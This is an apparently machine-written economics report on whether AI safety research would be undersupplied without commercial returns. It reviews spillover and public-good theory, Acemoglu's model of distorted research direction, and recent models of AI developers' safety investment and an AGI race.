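# Would AI safety research be undersupplied without commercial returns? Evidence from theory, history and current funding

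## What the question means and how it can be tested

Safety research aims mainly to prevent or reduce harm from a technology, rather than to make it more capable or cheaper. In artificial intelligence, it includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they arrive at their outputs, and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AI companies pay for some of this work and earn money from it. Other safety research earns its funder little or nothing, and economists have argued for decades that markets produce too little research of that sort. It is less clear whether this argument holds for AI safety, and whether governments, foundations and non-profits make up any shortfall.

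Suppose a research team finds a training method that makes any language model less likely to help someone build a weapon, and a competent engineer can copy the method from a short paper. The company that paid the team cannot charge its rivals for the method. It cannot charge its own customers much either, since almost none of them wanted help with a weapon. Everyone is a little safer, but the company loses money. The question is whether a company that foresaw this would have paid for the work and, if not, whether anyone else would.

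### Private return, social return and spillover

The private return to research is the gain to whoever paid for it. The social return is the gain to everyone, including the payer, and a spillover is the part of that gain that others receive without paying. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) explains that spillovers arise because other firms copy an invention, or learn from the research behind it, without bearing the full cost of the work. Patents prevent only some of this, since rivals can often invent around them. The paper cites an estimate, based on three decades of American company data, that research and development has a social return of about 60% and a private return of about 15%.

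They also retell Griliches's 1958 calculation that the average dollar invested in hybrid corn research was returning 700% a year by 1955, and that almost all of the gain went to consumers as lower prices rather than to seed and corn producers. Griliches recognized that such a figure leaves out research that failed, like the return on a successful oil well calculated without the dry holes. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) collects estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 of research spending. These numbers all concern research in general, so they make a gap plausible for AI safety but don't measure one.

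An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Research spillovers are beneficial externalities, but products can also cause harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that let people make intimate images of others without their consent. The harm to the victims does not appear in the developer's accounts. Most of the social return on research that prevents such harm goes to people other than its funder.

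### One project, with numbers

Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 100 to society, but the company that might fund it would capture only 20 of the 100. The company would lose 10, so it declines, and society forgoes a net gain of 70. If the company could capture 40, with everything else unchanged, it would gain 10 and fund the project.

In the second version, 60 of the 100 still goes to people who paid nothing, but the project is worth funding anyway. A private funder needs a return above its cost, which may be far less than the whole social return. If C is the cost, P the private return and S the social return, a worthwhile project fails to attract private funding only where P < C < S. A patent, a customer who cares about the result, a law that makes the company pay for the harm it causes, or a buyer who promises in advance to purchase the outcome could raise P from 20 to 40. Nobody knows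 these numbers beforehand, so they are best read as averages over the ways a project might turn out. Formal models of innovation also let the funder choose how much to spend, and in those models the shortfall is a smaller budget instead of a refusal to fund.

Research money can also go to the wrong projects. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes the central worry of innovation policy as both how fast research advances and which problems it addresses. Suppose the company in the example could also choose a rival project that costs 30, is worth only 50 to society, and would return 45 to the company. With a budget of 30, it can fund only one project, and it picks the rival. Society gains 20 net instead of 70, but this loss would not show up in a measure of total research spending, because the company spends 30 either way.

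The private return on research can also exceed the social return. Bloom and colleagues mention the "me too" drug, which is barely better than a competitor's but earns its maker a fortune by taking the competitor's customers. If a project costs 30 and brings in 40, of which 30 comes out of other firms' profits, society has spent 30 to gain 10. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models such a gap for investment in AI capacity, as opposed to safety, with a smaller benefit to society than to investors. So a difference between the two returns does not by itself mean that there is too little research.

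### Undersupply needs a benchmark

Undersupply means less research than funders would carry out if they counted its full social return. Low spending on AI safety doesn't by itself show undersupply. It would be the right amount if the best remaining project cost 30 and was worth 25 to society, and it might be if companies were already removing the danger through ordinary product work. Even a large sum can be too little if the danger is large enough.

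Stanford economist Charles Jones provides such a benchmark in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. For a 1% risk, this is about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers, without giving any weight to future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he could not name the exact figure but that it was far above current spending.

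The weak point of this argument, as Jones himself says, is that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. If no research now available would lower the risk, the right amount of research is close to zero, however much people would pay to reduce the danger. His benchmark also covers all efforts to reduce the risk, not only research. Even if spending fell short of the benchmark, that would not show that a lack of profit was the cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews evidence that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero, and that managers who hold a post for a few years have weak reasons to prevent very rare accidents. A company may therefore neglect safety research that would have been profitable.

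### Who gains from AI safety research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a wide definition of AI safety research that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find that people in the field often use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophes from future systems, and treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. The choice of definition affects whether safety research appears undersupplied, because the wide one includes much work that paying customers want. The same company can look generous under the wide definition and negligent under the narrow one. This report includes research on a wide range of harms, but only if preventing them is its main aim, because much research improves safety and performance together.

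To judge undersupply, it helps to sort safety work by who gains from it. Some of it makes a product more reliable for its buyers. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the underlying problem direct alignment, meaning whether an AI system accomplishes the goals of whoever operates it. In the paper's example, a developer called Ted wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias, so he removes the variable "race" from the data. The program picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. Ted would pay for a remedy, so one would expect the market to do fairly well here. Trout finds far less evidence that AI companies take too little care over product accidents, or over frequent small accidents, than over catastrophes. Even so, the seller may not capture the full value of the safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026)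 models a supplier of language models that may invest too little because the firms building on its model keep part of the benefit.

Other work produces methods, including tests, that all developers can copy, like the training method described at the start. Regulators, customers and competing laboratories can all learn from a good public benchmark (a standard set of problems for measuring AI models). For this reason, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) predicts that private funders will build too few. Trout adds that safety research has high upfront fixed costs, which the originator pays and copiers avoid.

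The remaining work protects people other than the company and its customers. In Korinek and Balwit's matching example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users engaged, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and changes nothing. Better engineering of the kind Ted needs would not help, because the system already does what Mark wants. Catastrophes are the extreme case. The developer would suffer too, so it gets some private return from preventing them, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Trout also notes that AI developers share a reputation, so an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could ruin the whole industry. Part of the benefit of preventing such an accident therefore goes to the developer's competitors.

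A project may fall under two of these headings. For example, a published method against weapons misuse is easy to copy and also protects outsiders, so it could go unfunded for either reason.

### Which of it is a public good

Writers on AI often call safety a public good. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the strict definition of that term to Paul Samuelson's 1954 work. Under this definition, one person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and keeping non-payers out is impossible or prohibitively costly. A good with only the first property, such as a streaming service, is a club good.

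The fullest attempt to apply the idea is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that markets may under-provide AI safety because companies bear its costs privately and cannot capture all its benefits. They distinguish the final good, a world in which AI is safe, from the tools and inputs that produce it. Computing power, funding and specialist staff are scarce, and those who control them can withhold them. The knowledge produced by safety research is not scarce in this way and is harder to withhold, although patents and secrecy can restrict it for a time.

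Applied strictly, the two tests give the following result.

| What the research uses or yields | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and researchers' time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Reliability of a paid AI product | Hardly | Yes | Club good |
| A safety method under secrecy or patent | No | Yes, for a time | Club good |
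| The same method, freely published | No | No | Public good |
| Lower risk of a worldwide catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

Blomquist and colleagues list the basic safety and reliability of AI systems among the fundamental public goods and compare it to clean air. The table is stricter than their paper because reliability that benefits only subscribers does not seem to be a public good, since the seller can refuse service to anyone who has not paid. Whether a copyable method is a public good depends on whether its owner publishes it. AI safety researchers have customarily published their methods, but a company can keep a method secret, which would raise its private return by depriving its rivals of the method.

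A public good need not be undersupplied. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor with enough at stake to provide the good alone, whatever others contribute. If a very large developer would capture 40 of the 100 in the example, it pays for the good and everyone else benefits without contributing. This matters most for what the paper calls "single best-shot" goods, where one breakthrough serves everybody. A new way to prove that a program behaves correctly might be one. Where safety depends on the least careful developer, a discovery by the most careful one achieves little until the others adopt it.

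Another difficulty is what the paper calls the safety-capability paradox. Incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms and tests for harmful content can be separated from work on making models more capable, but alignment research and reliability improvements often can't be. If commercial returns drive research, we would expect the work tied to capabilities to attract company money and the separable work to lag. This overlap also makes safety funding hard to measure, because a company can present ordinary product research as safety research.

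### Three comparisons

People who ask whether safety research needs profit may be making any of three comparisons, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

In the example, the comparison between no profit and profit is the change from 20 to 40. Only the private return changes, while the project and the other possible funders stay the same. If the project then starts, the private return made the difference. This is the literal meaning of "without commercial returns", but it leaves open whether a ministry or a foundation would have funded the project at 20.

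The comparison between profit and public money is about who makes better use of the 30. Bryan and Teodoridis have doubts about both. They think that safety concerns, and basic advances that are hard to profit from, may be easier to pursue outside the private sector. But they call a shift of AI development towards universities "no panacea", because academic scientists also have incentives, from journals, reputation and grants. Competition may also produce safety as a by-product, since companies trying to sell a better coding assistant may make AI more controllable without aiming for safety. Bryan and Teodoridis therefore want anyone who proposes regulation to identify the precise market failure first.

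The case is different when public money supplements profit, because a company and a public agency can both pay for the same project. If a project costs 30 and the company would capture 20, a grant of 11 lowers its cost to 19 and the project goes ahead. If the company would capture 40, it needed no grant, and an agency that pays the whole 30 merely replaces the company's money, which economists call crowding out. The agency can point to a finished project in both cases, so we can tell success from waste only if we know what the company would have done without the grant. Blomquist and colleagues raise the related worry that companies may invest less in safety advances they expect to have to share.

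### What each kind of evidence can settle

Economic models can show what follows from given assumptions, such as that a shortfall appears when the funder captures too little of the research's value, but they can't show what share an AI developer actually captures. Natural experiments, in which a law or historical accident changes the private return to some research but not to comparable research, come closest to the change from 20 to 40. Their drawback is that they come from other industries. Statistical studies of publicly funded research can show whether public money adds to private work or replaces it, but only on average and in fields whose output researchers know how to count.

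Case histories show how neglected projects got funding or why they never did, but writers tend to choose memorable cases and leave out the failed research that Griliches called "dry holes". Studies of researchers' pay and motives bear on how much safety work people would do for less money. Counts of AI safety papers, staff and spending show how much work is being done and whether it is growing, but judging whether it is too little requires a benchmark from elsewhere. The record of AI companies and public programmes is evidence about AI itself, which other fields can't provide. However, commercial pressure, public money and concern about catastrophe have all influenced that record at the same time, so it is seldom clear which of them was responsible for a given result.

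## Economic theory of how profit and public money steer research

The economic theory of research starts from the premise that people invent more when they expect to earn more. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the literature, Nelson (1959) stresses that perceived profit is a strong motive for invention, although inventors often work under great uncertainty. If that is right, people will tend not to do research that earns them nothing. Economists then have to explain why some valuable research earns so little.

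### Basic research

In another 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, Richard Nelson argued that firms spend too little on basic research. Basic research seeks understanding rather than a product, and its returns come from later inventions. Nobody can predict what those inventions will be, and a firm in one line of business can use only some of them, so others get the rest of the gain. The firm could keep its results secret, but basic research goes best when scientists can follow any lead and share everything they learn.

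Nelson also argued that if companies do any basic research, that is a sign that there is too little of it overall. If they fund projects until the last one only just covers its cost, society still gains more from that project than the company does. Another project like it would therefore be worth its cost to society, even though no company would pay for it. The argument assumes that public laboratories are about as efficient as private ones and that basic research projects are much alike. Nelson accepted that the second assumption does not hold, so the argument falls short of a proof.

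In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson later judged that much of his original paper had held up. The major exception was that some people had managed to patent the results of basic research. Such patents raise the private return, but Nelson thought they had caused problems because later inventors need those results.

### Three properties of knowledge

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to invention in general, which he treated as the production of information. He asked whether a competitive market would produce the right amount. The usual proof that competition uses resources well relies on several assumptions, and information violates three of them.

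One of these is that people can trade away their risks. In Arrow's ideal economy, a farmer could sell one contract to deliver wheat if the rain is good and another to deliver wheat if it is bad. The farmer's income would then be certain before anyone knew the weather, and the risk would pass to people willing to carry it. Real economies have only partial substitutes, such as insurance and company shares. Research is especially hard to insure because an insurer can't easily tell bad luck from lack of effort, and an inventor insured against failure has less reason to succeed. The risk therefore stays with inventors and their employers, who turn down some projects that would be worthwhile on average. A large company with many small projects can insure itself, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

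Another assumption, that the producer of something valuable can charge for it, is hard to meet for information. A buyer can't judge a piece of information before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Any buyer can also reproduce it for almost nothing and compete with the seller. Patents help up to a point. Arrow gave the example of elaborate tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer. So should anyone who is prompted by the discovery to test related metals, and anyone who benefits from the results of those tests. No workable patent law could make all of them pay. The difficulty is greatest for basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research.

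The last problem is indivisibility. A discovery costs the same to make whether one person uses it or a million do. Once it exists, the efficient price is only the cost of passing it on, but at that price the inventor can't recover the cost of making it. If the inventor charges more, some people who would have benefited go without. Arrow argues that these two failures trade off against each other, since a firm captures the value of its discovery by restricting its use. If the discovery were a safety method, some products would go without the protection.

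Arrow also compared the incentives to invent in a monopoly and in a competitive industry. Suppose a product costs 60 to make, sales equal 100 minus its price, and an invention reduces the cost to 50. A competitive industry charges 60 and sells 40 units, so an outside inventor can collect a royalty of 10 on each and earn 400. A monopolist already earns 400 by selling 20 units at 80, and the invention raises its profit to 625, so it gains only 225. If the invention reduced the cost to zero, the outsider would earn 2,500 and the monopolist would gain 2,100. The price in the competitive industry would then fall from 60 to 50, which is worth 450 to buyers, but the inventor would receive none of that. Arrow tentatively concluded that the market has a bias against major inventions. He acknowledged that a monopolist may find it easier to keep knowledge to itself, which would strengthen its incentive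 to invent.

He concluded that the best use of resources requires a government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to finance research. He added that this had always happened to some extent, with universities, governments and private individuals doing most basic research.

### Too much research

Later theorists found reasons why profit might draw too many people into research. *Innovation*, a 2021 handbook chapter by Bryan and Williams, describes two. First, a new product, like the barely improved drugs in the previous section, may mainly take customers from rival firms. Second, each firm in a patent race ignores how its own research lowers its rivals' chances of winning.

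Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to society, the first firm to make it collects the full 100, and each attempt costs 30. If three equally capable firms compete, each can expect a third of 100, which is more than 30, so all three enter. A fourth stays out because it would expect only 25. The three firms spend 90 on something that one of them might have found for 30, and the net gain to society falls from 70 to 10. The example overstates the waste if extra attempts bring the discovery forward or make it more likely. Still, the private return caused the excess spending here, and a stronger patent would increase it.

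Bryan and Williams conclude that we can't tell from theory alone whether an unaided market does too little or too much research. They add that empirical estimates put the social return well above the private return, even after allowing for races and lost customers. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) similarly notes serious theoretical objections to public support but keeps the presumption that too little research would happen without it.

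These estimates are averages over all research, so they may hide large differences between fields. No company will race to find a method it can't charge for. An economy could therefore have too many firms chasing the same profitable discovery and hardly anyone working on an unprofitable one. To see how that happens, we need a model in which researchers choose between fields.

### Two technologies and one pool of scientists

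*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) models a fixed number of scientists choosing between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as fossil fuels and renewable energy. A scientist who invents a machine for one of the technologies owns it and earns the profit from its sales. Scientists therefore move towards whichever technology pays better, until both pay the same. Because the number of scientists is fixed, each one who moves to one technology leaves the other, so the model covers only the direction of research.

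Externalities and differences in markups can both make this division of scientists a bad one. Harm to outsiders is an externality and doesn't reduce the inventor's profit, so too many scientists work on the technology that causes it. A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of production. A high markup makes inventing in a field more profitable without making the invention more useful. High prices also reduce how much people use a technology, which is a reason to want more of it, but in Acemoglu's model the effect on profit is stronger.

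He compares the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 that is best for society with the ratio that the market produces:

best ratio ÷ market ratio = [ (μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁) ]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

μ is a technology's markup and τ is the harm it does to outsiders. The elasticity σ measures how easily the economy can substitute between the two technologies (strictly, between the kinds of labour that work with them). If the markups are equal and neither technology does harm, the bracket equals 1 and the market gets the direction right. If technology 2 has the higher markup or does more harm, the result is below 1, and there is too much of technology 2.

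The remaining term, δ, stands for path dependence, the tendency of past advances in a field to make its next advances easier. Scientists are more productive in a field with a lead, so more of them join it and extend the lead. Falling prices counteract this, because the more advanced technology produces more, so its output gets cheaper and further inventions for it earn less. When δσ is below 1, the price effect is stronger and research continues in both fields. When δσ is above 1, almost every starting point leads to all the scientists working on one technology. The economy's starting point determines which technology that is, regardless of which is better.

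Even below that threshold, the exponent can turn a small distortion into a large one. Acemoglu uses patents from the car industry to estimate an exponent of nearly 6 for energy. He puts the externality of fossil fuels at 0.13 when he counts only damage within the United States, which makes the best ratio of dirty to clean technology 0.44 times the actual ratio. With an exponent of 1.2, the same externality would make the best ratio about 0.85 times the actual one.

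### Prevention and cure

Of Acemoglu's three applications, his health-care estimate is the closest to safety research because it compares technologies that prevent disease with technologies that treat it. He sorted American health companies into a preventive group, which included vaccine manufacturers, diagnostics firms and basic health providers, and a curative group, which included the major drug companies and makers of high-tech equipment. Prices were 46% above marginal cost in the preventive group and 170% above it in the curative group. He mentions the melanoma drug Yervoy, which cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months.

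With these markups and no externality, the bracket in the formula is about 0.5. Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.10 and δ at 0.07, which makes the exponent about 1.2. The best ratio of curative to preventive technology is then 0.43 times the actual ratio. He estimates the welfare loss at 5% to 6% of health-care consumption. Even at the best ratio, most medical research would be curative. By his patent figures, there are about 16 curative patents for every preventive one, and 0.43 times 16 is about seven.

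He also measured the distortion by health benefit per dollar. Using published estimates for 71 medical technologies, he calculated that preventive technologies produced about 60% more years of healthy life per dollar than curative ones, including the cost of the research. If this shortfall in curative technologies is treated as an externality and markups are left out, the best ratio is 0.58 times the actual one and the welfare loss is 17% to 18%. Less research is misplaced by this measure than by the first, but the welfare loss is much larger. The two losses should not be added, because high markups may partly explain why curative technologies produce less health per dollar.

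Acemoglu asks readers to treat all these results with "ample caution". The markups come from company accounts that don't separate a firm's products. He also had no detailed data on preventive and curative research, so he took σ and δ from a dataset on how medical articles about 279 diseases respond to the burden of each disease. Research may not shift between prevention and cure as it does between diseases. Some of his alternative specifications give ratios as low as 0.11. The direction of the result is more secure than its size, since the formula shows a bias towards cures whenever their markup is higher.

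### The case against public direction

Acemoglu still assumes that the market, through competition between companies and between scientists, is "best placed to experiment", and he doesn't argue that governments should decide what scientists work on. He accepts that governments have often failed when they tried to pick winning technologies. He also cites the British science writer Matt Ridley, who argues that innovation proceeds by many small steps and that governments inevitably hamper it when they try to influence its direction.

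Part of the objection is that a public funder has trouble knowing how much to spend. In principle, it should fund research until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere. Arrow considered this calculation even harder for research than for roads and bridges, and thought funders could at best adjust spending according to past returns. A company also has trouble predicting results, but it bears the loss when it guesses wrong.

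Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, described how this can go wrong in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, the Army Air Corps flew them, and the winner got a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, developing a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, and companies competed with drawings instead. They usually risked nothing, so they tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic promises. The winner then had no competitor left. Arrow also reports Hitch's view that governments avoid risky research projects and centralize too much. This complicates Arrow's case for public funding, which rests partly on private reluctance to take risks.

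Politics can also decide which projects get money. Acemoglu acknowledges that corruption and political problems damaged much past industrial policy, and that interest groups have often tried to block new technology to protect their own incomes. A brief from the Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that war brought the British and American governments into research funding. It says Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, argued for peacetime funding because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited. His motive is weak evidence of whether the funding was worthwhile, but people who argue for public research money often depend on it.

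Governments have a mixed record of steering research and industry. Among the studies Acemoglu cites, one finds that top-down incentives in Chinese universities distorted the direction of research. Another finds that traditional American defence research contracts became less effective over time, while contracts that gave researchers more freedom produced more successful innovations. In South Korea and Finland, however, support for broad sectors such as heavy industry raised productivity. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Terence Kealey's case against government funding of science, accepts part of his argument but points to the enormous payoff from public research in American agriculture and to private drug development's heavy reliance on publicly funded knowledge.

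Acemoglu replies to the sceptics that governments should correct only the distortions they can measure. An agency correcting for the damage from carbon emissions needs to estimate that damage, but it doesn't need to know which battery will work. This answer is good for energy but much weaker for AI, where nobody has a comparably developed estimate of the harm a model may do to outsiders, and where a funder has to choose between research projects whose value is disputed. His health-care calculation also assumes that the planner assigns scientists to fields without making mistakes, so an actual government would achieve less than the 5% or 6% gain.

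### Universities and firms

Unlike the arguments so far, the case for non-commercial research in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) does not rest on spillovers. The paper's model assumes full protection of intellectual property at every stage, so a firm can own whatever it discovers, yet universities still have a role.

The key difference between firms and universities in their model is who chooses the research questions. A firm can direct its scientists to the work with the highest payoff. A university commits to letting scientists follow their own interests, so some will work on something other than the useful question, but scientists value this freedom and will accept lower pay to have it.

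Whether a firm or a university gains more from research depends on how much a solution is worth. In a simplified example, a scientist who works on the useful question has a 50% chance of solving it. A firm pays her 10 and requires her to work on it. A university pays her 6 and lets her choose, and she chooses the useful question four times out of five, so the chance of a solution is 40%. If a solution is worth 100, the firm's expected gain is 50 minus 10, or 40, and the university's is 40 minus 6, or 34. If a solution is worth only 30, the firm's expected gain is 5 and the university's is 6. An early result is usually worth less than a late one, because several more steps have to succeed before anyone has a product. Aghion and colleagues therefore conclude that universities can be indispensable for early-stage research and that firms become more attractive later.

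Even perfect patents would not fully solve the problem of early research, because firms would still overpay for focus that isn't yet worth much. But academic freedom does not in itself favour safety, because scientists who choose their own questions may choose whatever is most exciting or best for their reputation. Acemoglu suspects this has already happened in AI, where many researchers most admire systems that match human performance.

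### Expectations for safety research

These arguments lead to different expectations for the three types of safety work in the previous section: making a product reliable for its buyers, producing methods that any developer can copy, and protecting people outside the transaction.

Companies should fund most of the reliability work themselves. Buyers pay for it, much of it is late-stage, and a firm can direct its engineers to the faults that drive customers away. Developers may even waste effort by racing to fix the same fault. A dominant seller with large existing profits may be an exception because, by Arrow's comparison, it may gain less from an improvement than a newcomer would. The case for public funding is weakest for this work, and the risk of crowding out private spending is highest.

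Safety methods that any developer can copy are close to the goods Nelson and Arrow described. One would therefore expect markets to supply too little of this research, especially at the early stage, where both the spillovers and the argument for academic freedom favour doing the work in universities. Stronger patents could attract private money, but fewer developers would then use the results.

Patents would do little to encourage research that protects outsiders, because few customers would pay for the results. This is the externality Acemoglu describes, and the remedies are to make developers pay for the harm or have someone else pay for the research. If AI progress is also strongly path-dependent, each year that profit favours more capable models makes further advances in capability easier relative to advances in safety, so a later correction would have to be larger.

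However, his model fits AI safety imperfectly, because it concerns two technologies that can replace each other, whereas a good deal of safety research improves the same system that capability research produces. If the two are poor substitutes, σ would be low, and the same externality would distort the direction of research less. Nobody has estimated σ, δ or τ for AI. Researchers who build formal models of AI developers have to assume values for such quantities, and the best estimates of how strongly research follows profit come from drug markets. Theory also can't establish how often a public funder would choose the wrong projects, and without that number no one can tell whether replacing the missing profit with public money would leave society better off.

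## Models of how much AI developers invest in safety

Economists have recently built models in which AI companies decide how much to spend on safety. Two of these, both from 2026, seem to reach opposite conclusions about competition. In one, competition leads firms to spend more on safety than suits their industry, while in the other it leads them to neglect safety. Jones's benchmark from the first section concerns how much society should spend and does not include companies. All three depend on numbers that economists had to assume, so the reasoning is more informative than the numerical results.

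### A provider and its business customers

Tsoy models a company that sells access to its language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. The provider bears neither loss. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by collecting safety data and training the model on it.

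The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm then decides how much further training to do and, finally, how much to sell. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. But firms have data that fit their own business better, so in the model n units of the provider's data are worth n^ρ units of a firm's data, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units from the provider do as much good as 10 from the firm.

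Each firm has a target for the total amount of safety training and makes up whatever the provider has left undone:

firm's target = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is the cost of accidents to the firm, λ is the price of a unit of its data, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate. Competition matters through A, which measures how much profit a firm gains when its costs fall. An agency whose chatbot has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Taking those customers benefits that agency but not the agencies as a group, so each does more safety training than they would choose if they decided together.

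In an invented example, five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and β is 1. Under Tsoy's formulas, A is 1.41 for a single firm and 0.38 for the industry's total profit, both as multiples of a firm's output. When β is 1, the target rises with the square root of A, so each firm aims for about 1.9 times as much training as would maximize industry profit. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds customers' gains from buying the product to the profits. A is 1.19 under that measure, so the firms' target is about 1.09 times the level that maximizes welfare. These results don't describe any actual market.

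They also don't mean that adding competitors makes products safer, because extra competitors can reduce the amount of safety training even when they increase it relative to the industry optimum. With two firms instead of five and nothing else changed, the target would be about 25% higher, because each firm would sell more and so save more by preventing accidents. But it would be only 1.3 times the industry optimum, and about 6% below the optimum for market welfare.

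The provider may do too little training even though its work benefits every firm. It earns money from fewer accidents only through higher fees, and it has to pay for the training before it negotiates them. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider charges by the token (a small piece of text), and a unit of data costs a firm four times what it costs the provider. A fee per token makes each sale more expensive for the firm, which then loses business to its rivals. As a result, the firm gives up half of its savings but the provider receives only about 35% of them. The provider then chooses this much training:

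provider's level = (number of firms × share of savings × ρ × cost ratio)^(1/(1 − ρ)) = (5 × 0.355 × 0.5 × 4)² ≈ 12.6

If the developer received all the savings, it would choose the best level, which is (5 × 1 × 0.5 × 4)², or 100. With a flat subscription, it would receive half the savings and choose 25.

This shortfall doesn't make the firms' products less safe as long as the firms also do some training. The provider's 12.6 units are worth about 3.5 to each firm, and 100 units would be worth 10. To reach a target of 20, each firm adds about 16.5 units in the first case and 10 in the second. The loss to society is the extra expense of the firms' data. If a unit of the provider's data costs 1, the total bill is about 341 instead of 299. (The provider's first unit is free because it represents the safety the model has before extra training.) The shortfall does reduce safety if the provider's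 training alone exceeds the firms' target, because the firms then add none. This can happen when the provider has many customers.

Public money can therefore have little effect on safety if it goes to the wrong recipient. If the government subsidizes the provider's training while the firms are still doing some themselves, the firms cut back by as much as the provider's extra work is worth to them. The subsidy may only make the same level of safety cheaper. Tsoy finds that subsidizing the firms would raise total safety in that situation, while subsidizing the provider would raise it only when the firms have stopped training.

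Tsoy also considers legal liability and minimum standards. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider recovers the cost through its fees. New liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. A minimum standard above the firms' target also makes products safer, but if it is too strict, firms may give up the model or the provider may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety regulation could make products less safe. Tsoy does not find this effect.

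Market welfare doesn't directly include the harm that customers suffer in accidents, and the conclusion that firms invest more than is best for market welfare depends on this omission. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and a modest amount reverses the result of the five-firm example. If training can prevent all of this harm, the firms' target becomes too low once the uncompensated harm to customers exceeds about 22% of the firms' own accident costs. If the two are equal, the target is about 20% below the best level. Including harm to people who aren't customers would widen the gap.

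Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models only smaller errors that become rarer as training data increase. He also assumes that AI changes a firm's costs only slightly, so no firm can use it to drive the others out of business. A model of a race needs nearly the opposite assumption, that the winner gains an enormous advantage.

### A race to be first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. One company then reaches AGI, and the result is either good or a catastrophe that harms all of them.

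Their main result is about fragmentation, or dividing the same total resources among more companies. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, each company in a more crowded race devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. The result assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed, but a new AI company usually brings in money from new investors.

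There is also a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative but companies keep racing anyway. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and a catastrophe costs every company 300, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. At 30%, winning is worth 70 − 90, or −20, so every company would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway at the same risk, a company that loses the race can expect −90, so winning is still better by 70. The break-even risk in this example is 25%, so the critical market size is the number of companies at which competition pushes the risk to 25%.

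The expected loss of 90 appears on both sides of the company's comparison and cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this its central argument and concludes that companies will race however large the catastrophe might be. The loss cancels completely only if someone is certain to build AGI and the risk is the same whoever builds it. A company that can make its own system safer still has some reason to do so, because a catastrophe would harm it too.

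In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI always arrives sooner if each company has more resources, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical market size. When there are few companies, more resources can reduce the risk because, as UChicago Harris explains, developers can then put more into safety as well as capability. In a crowded market, more resources increase the risk, plausibly because a company that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, while one that expects to lose either way mainly wants to avoid coming second. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few companies, and a subsidy could increase it in a crowded one. To choose between them, a regulator would have to know what companies expect AGI to be worth to them, which the companies have little reason to disclose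 truthfully.

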